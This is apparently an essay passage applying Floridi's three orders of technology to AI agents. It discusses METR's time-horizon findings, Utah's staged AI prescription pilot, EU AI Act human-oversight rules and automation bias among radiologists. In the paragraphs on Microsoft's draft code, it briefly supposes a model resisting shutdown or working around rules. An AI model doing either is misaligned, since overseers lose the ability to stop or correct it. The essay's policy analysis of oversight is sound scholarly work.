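If agency can take several forms, as Floridi argues, self-maintenance may be essential to the agency of living things but not to agency in general. Floridi had already described states and international organisations, which are not organisms either, as systems made up of many agents. Barandiaran and Almendros would answer that such a broad notion no longer distinguishes an action, such as reaching for a bicycle, from something that merely happens, such as being blown towards it by the wind.

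The classification of technologies is compatible with either view, provided that "user" is defined broadly. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that if an autonomous agent is just an automatic system that efficiently completes a sequence of tasks, extended language models may already qualify. Booking a train requires no more than that. If users had to meet the stricter conditions, share-trading systems and barcode scanners would not qualify either, and the third order would currently have no members.

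Barandiaran and Almendros also describe cases in which a person and a language model blend into a single process, as when the model keeps suggesting the next words to a writer. If the traveller and the AI agent formed a single user of the booking service, the third-order triple would become second-order. Treating person and system as one user is natural for writing with constant suggestions, but less convincing when a person gives an instruction and the system then works alone for hours.

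### Evidence on exponential development

Floridi claimed in 2013 that technology "starts developing exponentially" at the third order, but he did not specify what to measure. One possible measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR reported that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour on its largely software tasks.

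METR's result fits Floridi's description, because a quantity that doubles at a constant interval is growing exponentially. It does not confirm his explanation that machines' use of other machines causes the growth, since more computing power or better training methods devised by people could produce the same curve. Modems and barcode scanners had also been in use for decades before 2019, so the existence of third-order technology cannot by itself explain the recent pace.

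AI systems that help to develop AI are more relevant to the cause. Agents that write code or run experiments for an AI company use other software to improve the kind of technology they are made from, so advances in AI could plausibly lead to further advances.

However, an agent's success at such tasks does not show how much agents speed up the arrival of a new model. Measuring that would require comparing the company's progress with how fast it would have progressed without them.

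People still assign these tasks. Like the traveller, a researcher who gives one to an agent uses a second-order technology directly, with third-order relations further along the chain.

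## What the classification implies for governing AI

Floridi makes one direct remark about legislation in his 2013 article. Roads and petrol cars had come to depend on each other, which made electric cars harder to introduce. He concludes that the law should ease such transitions by "decoupling" what a society needs to keep, such as the roads, from what it needs to change, such as the petrol engine. He mentions incentives and disincentives as one way to do this.

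The same approach could apply to AI agents. Companies have begun to adapt websites to agents, and some may eventually stop maintaining pages for human visitors. A law could require banks and other essential services to keep letting people use them directly, while leaving companies free to change the underlying systems.

### Dependence on closed loops

When a technology connects other technologies to each other, people have no part in the interaction. Floridi calls this "internalisation" and recognises it as a source of the fear that ICTs will end up controlling human life. He suggests that in hyperhistory people could come to depend on technologies that no longer depend on them.

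People clearly depend on these technologies, since a supermarket whose scanners fail can barely sell anything. The technologies are only partly independent of people so far. Trading systems select trades automatically, but people supply their electricity, repair their hardware and pay for both.

Floridi also sees a benefit in the space outside the loop, where people can live while the machines work. He considers it unprecedented that so many people are moving there so quickly. The space exists only as long as the loop keeps running, so a machine failure affects people who had no part in operating the machines and may not know how to replace them. Floridi proposes no rule for this and ends by urging more careful thought.

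### Infraethics

In his essay on hyperhistory, Floridi argues that states are losing their place as the main political agents to other multi-agent systems, including the European Union, multinational companies and short-lived protest movements. He illustrates how such systems work with a coffee machine and a timer, which can make coffee at a set time when connected, though neither could alone. Responsibility can spread across a system in the same way, and Floridi expects this distributed responsibility to become more common.

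Floridi therefore wants societies to pay attention to what he calls "infraethics", the expectations and practices that make moral behaviour easier or harder without being moral in themselves. Trust, privacy, transparency and reliability are examples. He compares infraethics to pipes and moral values to the water they carry. Good pipes do not improve the water, but leaky ones waste it. A society of Nazi fanatics could have high levels of trust and loyalty, so infraethics has to be combined with good values.

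Floridi wants infraethics to be no more paternalistic than circumstances require. For example, requiring people to decide whether to become organ donors before they can get a driving licence is less paternalistic than registering every new driver as a donor unless they opt out, because it makes them think about the question without steering them towards an answer. He also recommends that agreements about infraethics include clauses for updating them, because nobody can fully foresee the effects of rules about information.

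The essay does not discuss AI agents, but the idea suits them. A website's operator cannot count on a visiting agent to feel embarrassed or fear prosecution, so some of the trust between them has to come from technical arrangements, such as a check that the agent is authorized to use its owner's bank card.

### Rules for a machine user

Floridi does not work out what the three orders mean for particular rules. The argument that follows is an inference from his classification.

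Many safety rules work through the person who uses a technology. Warning labels inform users, training courses teach them, and the state can take away a bad driver's licence. When the user is a machine, these rules have no person to apply to. The computer in a driverless car cannot sit a driving test in the ordinary sense, and the passenger has little reason to take one.

Some duties then have to move to the companies that develop or deploy the system, because they decide what it can do and where. Others can be built into protocols. For example, the Amex exchange slowed high-frequency traders by delaying every message, without having to persuade any trader to behave differently. Somebody also needs a way to stop the system. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill" function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once.

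This is a shift of emphasis, since manufacturers have duties under second-order technology too. Cars need working brakes even though drivers need licences. But a skilled driver can sometimes make up for a fault in the car, so more has to be right in advance when there is no driver.

Language models complicate the argument about warnings because they can process written instructions, so a notice addressed to AI agents might change what they do. The notice would still not work as a legal duty on the agent. An agent has no money to pay a fine, so any penalty would fall on a company or a person.

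### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah shows how a government can redistribute these duties. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has allowed Nolla Health's AI system to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the system then selects a treatment.

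Practising medicine ordinarily requires a state licence. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the office can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. The Nolla pilot began on 5 October 2026 and runs for a year.

| Patients | What the physician does | Position in the loop |
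|---|---|---|
| The first 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it | In the loop |
| About the next 500 | Reviews each prescription after the system has issued it | On the loop |
| All later patients | Reviews a sample | Out of the loop for most prescriptions |

"On the loop" only approximately describes the later reviews, because the physician can change a treatment that lasts for weeks but cannot stop the patient from receiving the prescription or applying the first dose.

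Published accounts of the physician reviews differ. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), physicians will conduct the later reviews daily and then check a sample every week. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) relays the company's description, in which two physicians approve each early prescription, reviews then take place at least weekly, and the final sample is 10 per cent of prescriptions each month. A physician will also examine every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a clinician.

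The classification does not distinguish between these stages of the pilot, although oversight varies greatly between them. Suppose the AI system uses prescribing software to send a prescription to a pharmacy's computer. This triple is third-order, and a physician's approval does not change its members, just as the traveller's approval of a payment did not change the order of the booking service. For the first 100 patients, a person is therefore in the loop of a third-order technology, which Floridi's general description of the third order rules out.

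The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) puts the main duties on the company, Nolla, which is fully responsible for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. Nolla's terms of use may not exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's output causes. The company must keep its test systems separate from the ones patients use, and it may not sell patients' data. All laws that the agreement does not expressly waive still apply. In Floridi's terms, the state has decoupled the rule it wants to experiment with from the protections that it is keeping.

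However, a state cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions about whether the system is a medical device, whether it needed federal review before launch, and whether a machine may prescribe such a treatment at all.

Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic had already caused a dispute. Doctronic's system has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes since January 2026. In April the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter making that recommendation, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026),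 the consumer group Public Citizen objected to the staged design of several pilots, warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

Officials told KSL that the state involved members of the board in developing the Nolla pilot (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Nolla must send the state monthly reports on how many patients it has served and what outcomes it has observed.

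### Human oversight in the AI Act

Utah's pilot gradually removes the physician from individual decisions. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires that people be able to oversee every "high-risk" AI system while it is in use. This category includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

Developers must design these systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, interpret their output and notice when something goes wrong. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and safely halt the system with a stop button or similar control. Under Article 14, overseers should stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

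For most high-risk systems, the Act puts a person on the loop without requiring them to approve each decision. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

Article 26 adds that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Rules about training therefore still apply even when a machine becomes the user, but to the overseer instead of the operator.

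None of these requirements apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU published an amending regulation on 24 July that postponed them. National Law Review and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* give 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Pinsent Masons. A prescribing system like Nolla's would probably belong to the second group if a company offered it in Europe.

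Many third-order technologies will remain outside Article 14 even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include booking trains or trading shares, so share trading, Floridi's main example, is left to financial regulation.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct sets rules for the model itself. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

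The two texts could complement each other, because a stop button is more useful if the model does not resist it, and the model's compliance helps little unless someone is in a position to stop it. But the Act is law, while the code is Microsoft's policy for its own products, and Microsoft can change it.

In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi is sceptical of non-binding rules that never become binding. He thinks international declarations on AI have multiplied until each new one carries little weight. Non-binding rules are more promising if they have a review date, a timetable for becoming law, specific duties for named parties and some form of monitoring. Without these, he argues, they can leave people worse off than having no rules, because the appearance of protection reduces the pressure for real protection.

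### How well people catch errors

A human overseer can create the same false reassurance. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale, and showed them a rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 ratings were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

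| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the X-rays that came with a wrong suggestion. The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without any. Judging X-rays also differs from checking acne treatments. Still, these were specialists doing their usual kind of work, and they were in the loop for every decision.

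The result matters for how Utah measures the pilot's success. ABC News reports that before the pilot can move to a new stage, the system must reach 95 per cent agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. If physicians see the system's choice before forming their own view, some of their agreement may be due to its influence. The state would learn more if physicians chose a treatment first and then compared it with the system's.

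The early samples are also small. If each of the first 100 patients receives one prescription and the cases are independent, a system with a true agreement rate of 90 per cent would still have about a 6 per cent chance of reaching the 95 per cent target. The safety condition is weaker evidence. If 3 per cent of patients were going to suffer a serious adverse event, the chance of seeing none among the first 100 would be about 5 per cent. Seeing none among 500 patients would rule out rates above about 0.6 per cent with similar confidence.

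Sampling is better at finding repeated errors than isolated ones. With a 10 per cent sample, a physician has a 90 per cent chance of seeing a particular mistake at least once after the system has made it 22 times. If physicians notice only half of the mistakes they see, the system would have to make the mistake 45 times before they had the same chance of noticing it. A mistake that causes a side effect should be found sooner, because a physician reviews all such cases.

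These weaknesses do not show that every decision needs a physician's approval. If reviewers miss most errors, removing them reduces safety less than it seems, and patients may get treatment sooner. The other safeguards then matter more. Nolla's system can choose only from approved treatments, cannot prescribe pills and does not treat severe acne. These limits are an example of what Floridi calls enveloping, and they prevent some serious errors even if no one reviews the system's decisions.

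### The people outside the triple

One objection to the phrase "out of the loop" is that it makes people seem absent when they have only moved out of view. Nolla's owners decide what to sell, its engineers maintain the system, and state officials can refuse to let the pilot continue, but none of them appears in the triple of AI system, prescribing software and pharmacy computer.

*AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023) gives reasons to take such wording seriously. The review, by AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI and describes what each encourages policymakers to notice. Calling AI an "autonomous system" draws attention to gaps in responsibility. Calling it a "black box" highlights how hard it is to explain, but can distract from the human decisions and value judgements behind it. Describing it as hidden human labour points to the workers whose effort goes into a supposedly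 automatic product.

A comparison can also affect who is liable for harm. In the United States, online services have legal protection for material their users post. Maas explains that if courts treat AI chatbots like search engines, the companies behind them may share some of this protection. If courts instead treat a chatbot as the creator of its answers, the company could be liable for false or unlawful statements.

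The effect of wording has limits. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read descriptions of crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read the "virus" description gave more support to measures resembling public health policy, but a majority in both groups still preferred law enforcement.

Floridi could answer that his triples describe how people use a technology and were never meant to list everyone responsible for it. The axe's triple, for example, also leaves out the blacksmith. He does address ownership in his paper on international declarations, where he points out that a few companies dominate AI development and that powerful actors can exploit fragmented regulation. The objection works only against someone who takes "no human user" to mean "no human responsible".

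Using the three orders as legal categories would create a further problem. Maas warns that a law's definitions can stop matching its purpose. For example, the Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union later developed a system that could carry them through space without technically putting them in orbit. A law on "third-order technologies" would have a gap from the start, because a driverless tractor ploughing a field fits none of Floridi's three patterns. Lawmakers can decide who must be able to stop the tractor and who pays for any damage without deciding which order it belongs to.
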